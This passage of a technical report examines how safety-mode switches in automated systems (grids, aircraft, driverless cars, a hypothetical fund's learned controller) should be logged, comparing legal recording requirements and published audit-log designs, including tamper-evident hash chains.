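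This is useful evidence, but the researchers looked at only four days and already knew which one had ended in a blackout. To set a threshold, Red Eléctrica would also need to know how often r is high on days when nothing happens. There had been earlier signs that ordinary limits could fail. On 22 April, voltage in the south-west rose by around 20 kV in less than two minutes and passed 435 kV, and some companies connected to the grid lost their supply.

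The N-1 criterion had a similar gap. It covers the loss of one element at a time, but a single cause, high voltage, disconnected many plants. Grid operators also could not monitor most rooftop solar panels, many of which switched themselves off as voltage rose. Red Eléctrica says the blackout resulted from a combination of events beyond the N-1 criterion. If so, a grid could meet the criterion and still be close to collapse.

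People in the control room had noticed some of the danger. EPRI listened to recordings in which operators discussed a shortage of plants able to control voltage in the south. The operators said the market's practice of choosing the cheapest plants first was an obstacle to bringing in more. After the second swing, Red Eléctrica decided to start a gas-fired plant in Andalusia, but the plant needed an hour and a half to start. Operators would have had to order it by 11:03 to have it running by 12:33.

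EPRI's strongest criticism is that the operators did not start running the grid more conservatively after the morning's first voltage problems. EPRI suggests that hydroelectric plants, which start much faster than gas plants, could have helped. A week later, Red Eléctrica was using what it called "reinforced operation". The grid had therefore lacked something like the fund's cautious mode, with a trigger that operators could act on before any limit was broken. Running extra plants costs money even on days when nothing goes wrong, which is a reason to set the trigger in advance rather than leave each operator to justify the expense.

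### What the grid's records established

The panel could order the main disconnections to the second and link them to rising voltage, but it could not explain every one. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April* (2026) reports that some owners told the panel they had no fault recordings from plants that tripped before the blackout. Other records came from clocks that were not synchronised accurately enough to put events in order. When three large losses fall within about 20 seconds, a clock error of a few seconds can make an effect appear to come before its cause.

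Some records existed, but investigators could not use them freely. Thirty-three generating companies agreed to let Red Eléctrica share their data and eight refused, according to Ebre Digital, a Catalan news site. For its own inquiry, the Spanish government asked 67 organisations for permission to publish their information, and only one gave it outright. The expert panel has since recommended a permanent framework for sharing data, so that investigators don't have to negotiate access after each event.

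Even complete voltage records can produce a misleading history if events are classified poorly. ENTSO-E also grades incidents afterwards on a separate scale, and *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) contains the panel's grading of the blackout. The blackout received the highest grade, but the overvoltage that caused it did not count as a violation in Spain. Voltage there was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, and the scale counts a violation only after 30 seconds. The earlier swings did not meet any criterion either. A reviewer who kept only the graded incidents and deleted the measurements would lose most of the explanation.

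### Air France 447, June 2009

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, published its final report in 2012. The aircraft had been flying on autopilot in "normal law", a mode in which computers interpret the pilots' commands and block dangerous ones. For example, the computers limit the angle at which the wings meet the air. If this angle is too large, the wings stall, or lose much of their lift. In this mode, the computers prevent a stall even if a pilot pulls the stick fully back.

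The aircraft left normal law because it lost reliable airspeed data. It measured airspeed with three sets of probes, and its computers rejected any reading that differed too much from the other two. They also reacted if the agreed speed fell by more than 30 knots in one second. Ice crystals blocked the probes at about the same time, so comparing their readings could not recover the true speed. The autopilot disconnected, and the controls switched to "alternate law", which had no protection against a stall.

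This switch worked in the opposite direction from the fund's escalations, removing a limit just as conditions became harder. The limit was removed because a protection based on false data could itself force the aircraft into a dangerous manoeuvre. But the fallback controller was now two pilots who had to take over without warning, at night and at high altitude, while the captain was resting outside the cockpit.

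The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, lost speed and stalled. Airspeed readings became usable again after about a minute, but the controls stayed in alternate law. The pilot kept making mostly nose-up inputs, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

A message on the display told the crew that the aircraft was in alternate law and had lost protections, and the second pilot read part of it aloud within seconds. Nobody discussed what the change meant for flying the aircraft. The BEA concluded that the crew never understood that the aircraft had stalled. The possible reasons it listed included the difficulty of recognising and understanding the consequences of alternate law, limited training with the stall warning, and confusing guidance on the pilots' displays. Mode confusion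 was therefore probably one cause among several.

The stall warning made the situation harder to understand. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped when the measured airspeed became so low that the computers treated the wing-angle readings as invalid. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right response, the speed rose, the readings became valid and the warning returned. A pilot who did not know this rule could take the silence to mean that the danger had passed. The fund would have a similar fault if its software rejected a reading as too extreme and then treated conditions as calm.

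Searchers recovered the flight recorders in May 2011, from a depth of about 3,900 metres. Until then, the BEA had floating wreckage and 24 automatic maintenance messages that the aircraft had sent by satellite. The messages showed that the airspeed readings disagreed and that the control law had changed, but they did not record what the pilots did next. Iced probes alone did not explain the crash either, since other crews had lost their airspeed readings and landed safely.

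Investigators established most of this from the recorders, which contained the pilots' commands, their conversation, the aircraft's movements and the control law in force. The engines and flight controls had responded to commands. But the data recorder did not store the airspeed displayed on the right side, where the pilot at the controls was sitting, or the position of the guidance bars that may have encouraged the nose-up commands. Investigators need to know what a person could see to judge that person's response to a mode change. The BEA therefore recommended recording the airspeed and guidance bars, and considering cameras aimed at the instruments.

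### Comparing the three failures

All three systems had spare capacity or backups that protected them against independent faults. Waymo had enough assistants for scattered requests, the Spanish grid could lose any one element, and the A330 could reject one bad airspeed reading. In each incident, a single cause produced several faults or requests at once, and the protection failed. As an invented example, suppose each of three probes ices up on one flight in 10,000. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together on one flight in a trillion. If one icing in ten comes from weather that blocks all three, they would fail together on about one flight in 100,000. The fund should therefore check whether its second volatility supplier takes prices from the same exchange as the first.

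In San Francisco and Spain, the fallback also harmed others when many units used it at once. Hundreds of stopped cars blocked the streets, where one would have been only a nuisance. A single solar plant disconnecting hardly changes the voltage, but each group that disconnected made the next disconnection more likely. A test of one controller would find neither problem. Funds that share a trigger could be tested together in a simulation where all of them try to sell on the same morning.

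The Spanish grid is the clearest case of a stress measure that did not detect the real danger, because voltage can be within its limits while the ability to control it is disappearing. Waymo's trigger worked for each car but did not account for the queue, so cars kept sending requests for help after responses had become slow. On the A330, the stall warning depended on the same airspeed data that had already failed. Each system could have used a second measure: the speed of voltage changes in Spain, the waiting time in San Francisco, and, on the aircraft, a stall warning that stayed on when its data became invalid during a stall.

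People's awareness of the mode differed more between the cases. The Air France crew had a message about the mode but did not work out its consequences. The Spanish operators recognised some of the stress but had no stricter mode they felt ready to impose. San Francisco's emergency staff could see the stopped cars but could not quickly reach anyone able to move them. The fund's staff would need to know which limits had changed, what they themselves had to do and by when, and they would need to practise it, because a notice such as "crisis mode active" would solve none of these problems.

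These cases show how mode schemes can fail but not how often they do. Investigators choose events because the outcome was bad, while a switch that works usually leaves only a log entry. The BEA looked at more than a dozen other flights on which A330s or similar A340s had lost reliable airspeed readings, and none crashed. Waymo's cars had handled smaller outages. An inquiry into a failure also does not reveal how many accidents the same rules had prevented, so an owner cannot judge from these three events whether a scheme is worth having.

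## What laws and standards require to be recorded

The Iberian inquiry lacked fault recordings from several plants, and some of its records were timestamped by badly synchronised clocks. Owners tend to keep only the records they need for their own purposes unless a law requires more. Several of the laws discussed here require records that capture at least part of a switch, though none was written for mode schemes.

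*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep to their lane without a driver's input. The EU AI Act covers AI systems it classes as high-risk. Securities rules in the EU and the US cover orders, including those sent by trading algorithms. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) advises banks on the models they use.

| Rule | Events to record | Reason and version | Clock accuracy | Kept for | Who may read it |
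|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | System on or off, request to the driver, emergency or minimum-risk manoeuvre, collision, severe failure | Reason for some events, software version for all | 1 second | Until newer entries overwrite it | Left to national and regional law |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Events that help to identify risks or monitor the system | No general list of fields | None set | At least 6 months | Provider or deployer, and authorities on request |
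| EU trading rules, high-frequency firms | Orders, cancellations, executions, quotes | Software changes, in a separate record | 100 microseconds (2017 standard) | 5 years | Regulator on request |
| US trading rules, brokers | Orders received, routed, changed, cancelled or executed | No reason for the trading decision | 50 milliseconds | 3 years | SEC, exchanges and FINRA |
| US model-risk guidance | None listed | None listed | None set | None set | Not specified |

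### Lane-keeping cars

Regulation 157 is the only one of these rules that lists individual mode switches. It took effect on 22 January 2021, and the United Nations treaty register lists 57 parties. It applies to cars that steer and control their own speed, up to 130 km/h, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The system need not be a learned controller, but it works much like a mode-switching scheme. The car drives itself until it issues a "transition demand" for the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, or if there is a severe failure, the car carries out a minimum-risk manoeuvre. It has a separate emergency manoeuvre for an imminent collision.

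Every such car must have a data storage system that records enough to determine how the automation and the driver interacted. After a crash, that largely means finding out which of them was driving. The car must record each activation, deactivation, transition demand and minimum-risk manoeuvre, and the start and end of each emergency manoeuvre. It must store ordinary lane changes only if they happen shortly before something more serious, such as a collision, so routine driving doesn't fill the memory.

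The required reasons are coarse. The record of a transition demand must give one of eight, such as a system failure, an unbuckled driver or an "unplanned event". Unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching emergency vehicle and a load falling from a truck, so a reviewer who finds that code can't tell what the car had detected. The regulation lists no reasons for a minimum-risk manoeuvre, so the reviewer has to infer one from earlier entries, such as a transition demand that the driver ignored.

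Each entry needs a date and a time accurate to within one second. At 130 km/h, a car travels 36 metres in one second. If several entries from one car have the same timestamp, the data must still show their order. The order of entries from two different cars may be unclear, because their clocks could differ by up to two seconds.

The regulation sets no minimum retention period. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest, subject to any national rules on availability. A footnote mentions a proposed capacity of 2,500 timestamps, which one country's study equated with six months of use. That is about 14 entries a day, so a car that produced twice as many would start overwriting its oldest records after about three months.

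Anyone with lawful access must be able to read the data through the car's standard diagnostic port, even if the main power supply has failed. In passenger cars, the data must also survive a crash as severe as those in official impact tests. National or regional law determines who has access. When someone retrieves the entries together with the crash recorder's data, the law can also require the date and time to be removed, leaving only the interval between each entry and the event that triggered the recorder. This protects the driver's privacy, but a reviewer could not then match the entries with outside events, such as a power cut.

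### The newer UN rules on driverless cars

The UN's vehicle forum adopted rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), but they were not yet in force as a binding regulation at the start of December. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the two texts as UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. Regulation 185 belongs to the same treaty as Regulation 157. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a separate agreement that includes the United States, and countries have to write it into their own law before it binds anyone.

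Regulation 185 is not yet in force, because the treaty's parties can still object to the draft the forum voted on. The United Nations (2026) notified them of the draft on 30 July, and they have six months to object. If no more than a fifth object, the regulation takes effect on adoption, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

The new rules would add two useful kinds of record. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* summarises the recommendations on data storage, which the drafting group later moved into annexes of both texts. The car should record each time it leaves its operational design domain (the conditions its makers designed it for), which is close to recording when stress begins. Around events such as collisions, it should also store a series of measurements of its movements and what its sensors detected. The group agreed to make visual images mandatory too.

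A reviewer could use such data to check whether the car was right to switch, which is not possible with the codes in Regulation 157. But a switch that leads to no collision may leave only a log entry. The missing detail would matter in an event like the one in which Waymo's cars stopped in San Francisco.

The texts leave much else to the manufacturer. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. The draft does require protection against unauthorised access to the stored data and against manipulation. Lane-keeping cars may stay under the older recording rules in Regulation 157 for some time. According to the Council of the EU, Sweden asked whether the drafting group planned to bring that regulation into line with the new provisions, and the forum also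 had amendments to it on its June agenda.

### The EU AI Act

Unlike Regulation 157, the AI Act mostly specifies what logs are for rather than what they must contain. Article 12 of the 2024 text requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale and monitor its operation in use. Only remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, has a minimum list of fields. The list includes the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

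Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 19 sets this rule for the provider, usually the company that developed the system, and Article 26 sets it for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. An electricity company that bought a learned controller and ran it on its own computers would probably have to keep the logs itself. Other laws can require a longer period, and financial institutions keep these logs with the records they already hold under financial law.

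Six months is a short time to keep records for an inquiry. Searchers took almost two years to recover the flight recorders of Air France 447. After an obvious disaster, someone will usually order the owner to preserve everything, but a threshold can be slightly wrong for a year before anyone notices. By then, the owner may have lawfully deleted the first months of evidence.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before stand-alone high-risk systems would have had to comply. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, those systems must now comply by 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. The National Law Review gives credit assessment and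 critical infrastructure as examples of the first group, and medical devices as an example of the second. An insulin pump with a learned controller could therefore have until August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date have a grace period, which generally ends if their design changes significantly.

The imaginary fund would probably not have to comply, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not managing an investment portfolio. These articles mostly don't apply to cars either, because the Act leaves their technical requirements to vehicle law.

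### The logging standards

Technical standards are supposed to turn Article 12's purposes into requirements engineers can build to. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, sets requirements for event logging in AI systems of any kind, and a European companion, prEN 18229-1, links that work to the Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the two standards bodies divide the task this way to avoid writing the same rules twice. Neither standard was finished in June 2026, when the international one had reached its final draft and the European one was out for comment.

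The draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has separate provisions for events that may signal a hazardous situation, a substantial modification or a problem after sale. Other provisions cover log storage, log protection and regular reassessment of which events to record. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the draft distinguishes changes inside the system, such as sensor values or performance, from changes outside it, such as its users or environment. Either kind could trigger a mode switch. A volatility threshold responds to the environment, while the accuracy gate that Sanderink tested responds to the model's performance.

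The draft also requires providers to use risk management to identify the events they should log. This is sensible for a standard that covers both exam grading and power grids, but it means two providers could follow the standard and keep quite different records of the same kind of switch. A provider that regards escalation as a hazard would log it in detail, while one that regards it as the safety system working normally might log very little.

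### Order records in finance

Trading rules require far more precise records, but these records cover orders. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms, a firm engaged in high-frequency trading must keep a time-ordered record of every order it places, including those it cancels. Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which supplements MiFID II, requires the firm to keep these records for five years. The EU's original clock standard, Delegated Regulation 2017/574, allowed such a firm's clock to differ from universal time by at most 100 microseconds and set a limit of one millisecond for most other algorithmic trading.

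In the US, brokers report each stage of every order in stocks and listed options to a shared database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. Their clocks must be within 50 milliseconds of official time, or within one second for events people handle manually. These limits are much tighter than those for cars because regulators use the data to work out which of many competing computers acted first, and a difference of one second would put thousands of orders in the wrong sequence. The same difference matters little when deciding whether a driver had taken over.

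Delegated Regulation 2017/589 also sets rules close to a mode scheme for firms that use trading algorithms. These firms must block orders above preset sizes and values, and must be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. After a strategy has run a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated member of staff manually turns it back on. For each material change to its trading software, the firm must record the date, the nature of the change, and who made and approved it. In the US, the SEC's Market Access Rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and to keep a written description of these controls.

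The fund trades once a day through a broker, so most of these duties would fall on the broker, which never learns what the controller proposed. On day 5 of the worked example, the fund held 58% in stocks and its controller proposed 68%. The new crisis cap and the daily limit reduced that to 48%. The broker received an order to sell stocks worth 10% of the fund, and would record it correctly to the millisecond. Anyone reading that record would think the controller had become more cautious on the first day of the crisis, although it had proposed buying stocks.

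### US guidance on model risk

The main US text on the use of models in banking was SR 11-7, a letter that the Federal Reserve issued in 2011 and replaced with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. The two other federal bank regulators issued the same guidance in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) and the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

SR 26-2 is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. The earlier SR 11-7 called for documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works and what its limits are. SR 26-2 says only that "adequate" documentation supports good management, for example by helping a bank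 track recommendations, responses and exceptions. It does not specify which events or fields to record, or how long to keep the records.

It is also unclear whether the guidance covers a mode scheme. Its definition of a model excludes deterministic rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A careful bank would treat a rule such as "above 1.8, cap stocks at 25%" as part of a model even though it is deterministic, because the reading is a statistical measure of volatility and someone presumably chose 1.8 by studying past markets. The guidance also excludes "agentic" AI without defining the term. A bank could argue that a learned controller that trades by itself is agentic, in which case the guidance would cover neither the controller nor its switching rules. The guidance still expects a bank's general risk management to determine suitable controls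 for anything it excludes.

One recommendation, that banks compare a model's outputs with what later happened, supports keeping better records. When a controller's actions are capped, its output is the action it proposed before the cap was applied. A bank that kept only its executed trades therefore could not make the comparison on days when the caps changed those trades.

### Rejected proposals, threshold versions and reasons for return

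None of these rules expressly requires an owner to keep actions that a learned controller proposed and the caps rejected. Regulation 157 comes close, since a car must record that it reduced or suppressed the driver's input, but the car need not record that a safety check refused an action the automation proposed. If a driver tries to switch the system on while it is unavailable, the car must display the refusal but need not record it. The AI Act could indirectly require rejected proposals to be recorded where a provider needs them to identify a risk, but much would depend on the provider's own analysis.

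The rules are better at covering which version of the thresholds was in use. Under Regulation 157, a reviewer must be able to identify the software in the car at the time of each event. This reveals the thresholds only if they are part of that software and the manufacturer has kept old versions. A reviewer could use the EU's record of changes to trading software to work out by date which version was running, provided the firm treated a new threshold as a material change. A firm that stores its thresholds in a separate settings file might not treat it as one. The AI Act's reference to substantial modifications is weaker still, because moving a threshold from 1.8 to 1.9 would rarely count as a substantial modification.

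The laws and standards almost never require a record of why a system returned to a looser mode. Lane-keeping cars record the end of an emergency manoeuvre but not the reading that ended it. After a handover, the driver's decision explains why the system was reactivated, but the fund returns to a looser mode automatically. The EU trading rules specify who may turn a disabled strategy back on but do not require a record of why they did. This gap is serious because returning too early exposes the fund to the same losses as escalating too late.

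Requiring systems to record every proposal has drawbacks. A car that stored ten proposals a second would produce 36,000 an hour, while the 2,500 entries are meant to last six months. Detailed logs can also reveal where a driver went or how a firm trades. These objections matter little for the fund, which would store about 250 proposals a year and could keep them confidential. A car could store only the proposals from the few seconds around each switch, which would take a small fraction of the space.

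## What an escalation record should contain and how reviewers use it

Recording laws rarely require a record of a controller's rejected proposals or of the reason it returned to a looser mode. A designer can avoid such gaps by starting from the questions a reviewer will ask about a switch and recording whatever is needed to answer them. The table does this for day 5 of the worked example, when the imaginary fund entered crisis mode. The times, version numbers and staff actions are invented for the table, and the rest comes from the example.

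| Question | Field | Record for day 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Which event is it? | Event number and time of the switch | Event 2, day 5, 15:30:00 |
| What was known? | Reading, source and time of measurement | 2.1, main supplier, 15:29:50 |
| | Check on the reading | 2.0 from the second supplier |
| | Mode and timers before the switch | Cautious since day 2, no calm readings |
| | Holding before the trade | 58% in stocks |
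| Which rule fired? | Rule and new mode | At 1.8 or higher, enter crisis mode |
| | Rule version | 7 |
| What did the controller propose? | Proposal and controller version | 68% in stocks, controller version 3 |
| What did the system execute? | Limits in force | Crisis cap 25%; daily limit 10 points, which takes priority |
| | Executed action | 48% in stocks |
| | Limits not met | 23 points above the cap |
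| Who was told? | Recipient, time sent, time acknowledged | Duty manager, 15:30:05, 15:38:20 |
| Who overrode it? | Name, time, order and reason | Nobody |
| What happened next? | Holding each day until it meets the cap | Day 6: 38%; day 7: 28%; day 8: 25%, cap met |
| Why did the mode end? | Readings, rule, new mode and approver | Day 10: readings of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, all below 1.3; cautious mode; automatic under version 7 |

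Some facts in the record only became available after day 5, so the system should write one entry at the switch and add later facts as new entries under the same event number. It should never edit an earlier entry, so that a reviewer can separate what staff knew at 15:30 from what they learned afterwards.

If nobody overrode the switch, the override field contains "nobody", because a blank could also mean that the software failed to store an override. The record includes the time of measurement because arrival times alone would make old data look fresh, such as the Friday prices still in the S&P 500 index on Monday, 24 August 2015. A manager can receive a notice and still respond wrongly, as the crew of Air France 447 did, so the acknowledgement shows only that the notice was received.

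### How published designs compare

Zhang's options-hedging system stores an "explanation record" whenever its safety layer changes a proposed trade. The record lists the limits that affected the trade and their plain-language names, the tightest limit and how much room it left, the size of the change, and a written explanation. For day 5, the size of the change would be 20 percentage points, but a reviewer would also need the proposal itself to know whether the controller had proposed buying or selling. If it had proposed cutting stocks to 28%, the daily limit would have produced a holding of 48%, which is also a change of 20 points.

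Explanation records also don't cover mode switches. If the fund entered cautious mode on a day when the controller proposed a permitted trade, the system would not store an explanation record. The record's five items leave out the rule version, the people notified and the result, although Zhang separately recommends stamping output files with a fingerprint of the settings.

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller record for AI agents that arrange hospital discharges, referrals and similar tasks. An agent proposes each step, and a separate program of fixed rules approves it, returns it for changes, blocks it or passes it to a person. The record contains the data consulted, every rule applied and its version, the alternatives considered, the people who must sign off and the action taken. A linked log entry identifies the exact build of the checking program, so that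 a reviewer doesn't rerun an old decision on newer software. In the sample record, an agent proposes sending a patient's papers to a nursing home without a required screening form. The record identifies the rule that the proposal failed, version 2.1 of a discharge policy, and includes an instruction to attach the form first.

Wu and colleagues tested the design on stored and synthetic patient data, not in live care. The program approved none of the steps, partly because the data lacked required forms. The tests therefore can't show how well the record captures an executed action and its result.

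A record also needs the system's state at the time of the action, which can differ from its state at the time of the request. Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, gives the example of a team that has spent 9 credits of its daily limit of 10. Two agents each request a transfer of 1 credit. Both requests pass a check against the 9 credits already spent, so both transfers go through and the team has spent 11. Each decision was correct for the state it used, so two separate records would not reveal the error.

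In a test with 256 competing transfers, a system that checked first and acted later let through 79 on average, although only 50 were valid. Peng's system, MasuGate, let through exactly 50. It protects the relevant state from other changes while it checks the rules and carries out the action. It writes its record in the same database session as the effect, and the record links the request, the rule, the state consulted, the decision and the effect.

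Human approval lengthens the delay. Suppose a manager approves a return from crisis to cautious mode at 10:00, when the reading is 1.2, but the system doesn't act until 10:30, when the reading is 1.9. The system should check the reading again before switching and record both values. Peng's design similarly rechecks a delayed approval unless it has reserved the budget or other resource the action needs.

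Tolay (2026), in *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge*, pays more attention to why a restriction ends. The paper proposes a controller that protects networks of internet-connected devices such as cameras and thermostats. Its eight states include normal operation, observation, rate limits, temporary blocking and a state for undoing a restriction. A table lists each state's trigger, permitted action, exit condition and required log contents. When the controller undoes a restriction, it must log the cause, the previous action, the new state and whether a check confirmed the change. On day 10, the fund could likewise check that the order system had gone back to the 60% cap and log the result. However, Tolay's general list of log fields includes the AI model version but not the policy version, and the framework is a proposal without measurements.

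### Detecting changes to the log

After a large loss, someone may want to alter the record. If each entry has a sequence number, deleting one from the middle of the log leaves a visible gap. A gap also appears when an entry never reaches the log, provided the system assigns the number before trying to write the entry.

Hash chaining makes edits detectable as well. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data. In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on its contents and on the previous entry's hash, so changing one entry alters every later hash.

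The example uses a toy hash that a reader can check by hand. It adds the stress reading, in hundredths, to seven times the previous hash and keeps the last three digits. The log has one entry for each of the fund's first three switches. Someone later changes the reading for day 5 from 2.1 to 1.7, so that the switch to crisis mode looks like a mistake.

| Entry | Day | Original reading | Original hash | Altered reading | Recalculated hash |
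|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 7 × 0 + 90 → 090 | 0.9 | 090 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.1 | 7 × 90 + 210 → 840 | 1.7 | 7 × 90 + 170 → 800 |
| 3 | 10 | 1.0 | 7 × 840 + 100 → 980 | 1.0 | 7 × 800 + 100 → 700 |

If the person changes only the reading, entry 2 no longer matches its stored hash of 840. If they replace that hash with 800, entry 3 no longer matches. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate every later hash. A real system would apply a cryptographic hash to the whole entry, because the toy version has only 1,000 possible values, which makes it easy to defeat.

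An insider who controls the log can still rewrite the whole chain. The fund can protect against this by regularly sending the latest hash to an outsider, such as its auditor. If the auditor received 980 after day 10 and the rewritten chain ends in 700, the mismatch reveals the change. The auditor's copy can also reveal that the last entries were deleted, which the chain alone can't show because a shortened chain is still valid. If someone changes a new entry before the next hash goes out, the auditor can't detect it, so the fund should send a hash soon after each switch.

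Wu and colleagues combine a hash chain with a digital signature on each entry, an outside witness, storage that prevents overwriting, and a read-only copy for oversight staff. They see no need for a blockchain when a single institution runs the system. In their tests, adding an entry typically took less than 0.04 milliseconds regardless of log length, and checking a chain of 100,000 entries took 0.66 seconds, so speed is no reason to avoid chaining.

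None of these methods ensures that an entry is accurate. If a broken feed reports 0.3 during a crash, the system will store and sign that reading, and the auditor will still receive a valid hash for the log. The chain also can't reveal an event that the software never detected. Reviewers need independent data for that, such as a second supplier's readings and the broker's trade confirmations.

### Whether to act when the log fails

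The checkpoint in Goujon's design follows a strict rule of "no record, no action". Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes a similar control layer for AI agents that issue refunds, change access rights and deploy software. An action can run only with a signed permit for that exact action. The layer stores its decision before returning it and treats a failure to decide as a refusal. In 200 tests with timeouts or an emergency stop, it refused or postponed every action. Storing a decision usually took less than a millisecond.

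Refusing a switch to crisis mode leaves the fund exposed to the crash, unlike refusing a refund, which moves no money. Suppose the log fails just before the switch on day 5, and stocks then fall by 5% on each of the next three days. The example assumes the controller keeps proposing 68%, and it ignores compounding and any effect of prices on the percentages.

| Response to the failed log | Holding at the end of days 5, 6 and 7 | Loss on days 6 to 8 |
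|---|---|---|
| Switch to crisis mode anyway | 48%, 38%, 28% | 5.7% |
| Refuse the switch, keep trading | 60%, 60%, 60% | 9.0% |
| Refuse the switch and all trades | 58%, 58%, 58% | 8.7% |

Following the strict rule would cost the fund at least another 3% of its value. If the rule blocked only the switch, the fund would even buy stocks on day 5. On day 10, refusing the return to cautious mode would keep the holding at 25%, so the fund might miss a recovery but would take no new risk. A better rule would therefore let the fund tighten its limits without a record, but not loosen them.

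Under this rule, the most important switches could leave no trace. An insider who wanted the fund to sell could disable the log first. A backup log on a separate device would solve much of this problem, and it would need to hold only the sequence number, the reading, the rule version and the two modes. The fund could later copy the entry into the main log and mark it as late. If both logs failed, the fund should still escalate and alert someone by another route, because reviewers could reconstruct much of the missing record from the data supplier and the broker, but the fund could not recover a loss caused by failing to escalate.

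The rule depends on tighter limits being safer, which is not always true. Tolay generally requires higher confidence or a person's approval before the controller disconnects critical equipment such as a hospital monitor, because disconnecting it could cause harm. The system's owner must decide for each switch whether a wrong restriction or a missing one would be worse.

### How much to record

The fund can store a full record of every day. Entries in Wu and colleagues' timing test averaged 484 bytes, so 250 daily entries of that size would take up about 120 kilobytes a year. A network controller that acts every 10 milliseconds makes 8.64 million decisions a day, and recording them all at that size would take about 4.2 gigabytes a day.

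The owner can decide what to keep by listing the claims they want to support and recording what someone would need to check them. To show that every switch followed the rules, the fund needs the readings and modes for every day, including days without a switch. To show that the caps reduced losses, it needs the controller's proposals and later prices. To show that the controller doesn't become more aggressive in a crisis, it also needs proposals from calm days for comparison. Checking these claims doesn't require a record of the activity inside the neural network.

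However, such records may lack the data needed to answer questions nobody thought of beforehand. After the Iberian blackout, researchers at Comillas could test a new warning sign because the ordinary voltage measurements still existed. The fund should therefore keep its raw market data as well as the stress reading calculated from it.

A fast controller can hold the last few minutes of data in temporary memory and save them permanently whenever the mode changes, but this would discard the evidence of crises that the trigger missed. Also saving one minute in every hundred at random would add only about 42 megabytes a day in the example above and give reviewers some records of ordinary operation to examine.

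Storing a hash in place of the data saves space but limits later review. Fatmi's sample record contains a hash of the system's state, which a reviewer can use to confirm that a saved copy is genuine but not to reconstruct a lost one. Wu and colleagues' sample record includes a database query for a patient's current medicines, and the same query could return a different list a month later. Their design also takes a fixed snapshot of the data for each decision, and the owner has to keep that snapshot for as long as the record.

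Attackers can also exploit detailed logging. Tolay warns that they could create so many events that the log fills up or staff can't keep up with alerts. Sampling and grouping routine events reduces the load but loses detail during the attack. Reserving separate log space for mode switches would keep routine entries from crowding them out.

### Replaying the rules

A review can begin with a replay, in which a program applies the stored version of the rules to the stored inputs. For day 5, the inputs are cautious mode, a reading of 2.1 and a count of zero calm readings. Version 7 of the rules gives crisis mode, and the limits then give a holding of 48%, both of which match the record.

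If the replay doesn't match the record, the record might be missing an input, the software might have a fault, or someone might have altered the data. The program should also replay days without a switch, because a missed escalation leaves no escalation record to review.

Replay can also show how different rules would have worked. Fatmi's design reruns old decisions under new policies without running the agent or carrying out any action. Lowering the fund's exit threshold for crisis mode from 1.3 to 1.1 would have kept that mode in force until day 12 instead of day 10. But the replay can't show the exact trades, because a different mode could have led to different proposals.

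A successful replay shows that the system followed its rules, but reviewers have to compare the switches with what happened in the market to judge whether the rules were good.

### Near misses, false alarms and time in each mode

Reviewers who look only at escalation records will never find a crisis that the trigger missed. They should also work backwards from results, for example by listing the fund's ten worst days of the year and checking which mode was active on each. A large loss in normal mode may point to a hazard that the stress reading doesn't measure.

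When a reading is close to a threshold, a small difference can change how long a mode lasts. On day 8 the reading was 1.2, just below the exit threshold of 1.3. If it had been 1.3, crisis mode would have lasted until day 11. If many switches are this close, noise in the data may be determining how long the fund stays in each mode.

Reviewers should count two kinds of false alarm separately. If the reading was wrong, the fund needs better data or a better way to check it. If the reading was correct but no crash followed, the switch may still have been sensible. Knowing the later prices makes this hard to judge fairly, so reviewers should first see only the data the system had at the time. Wu and colleagues propose a related check for setting thresholds, in which clinicians who did not write the rules judge a sample with extra cases near the threshold. Their disagreements count as evidence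 that the rule is unclear.

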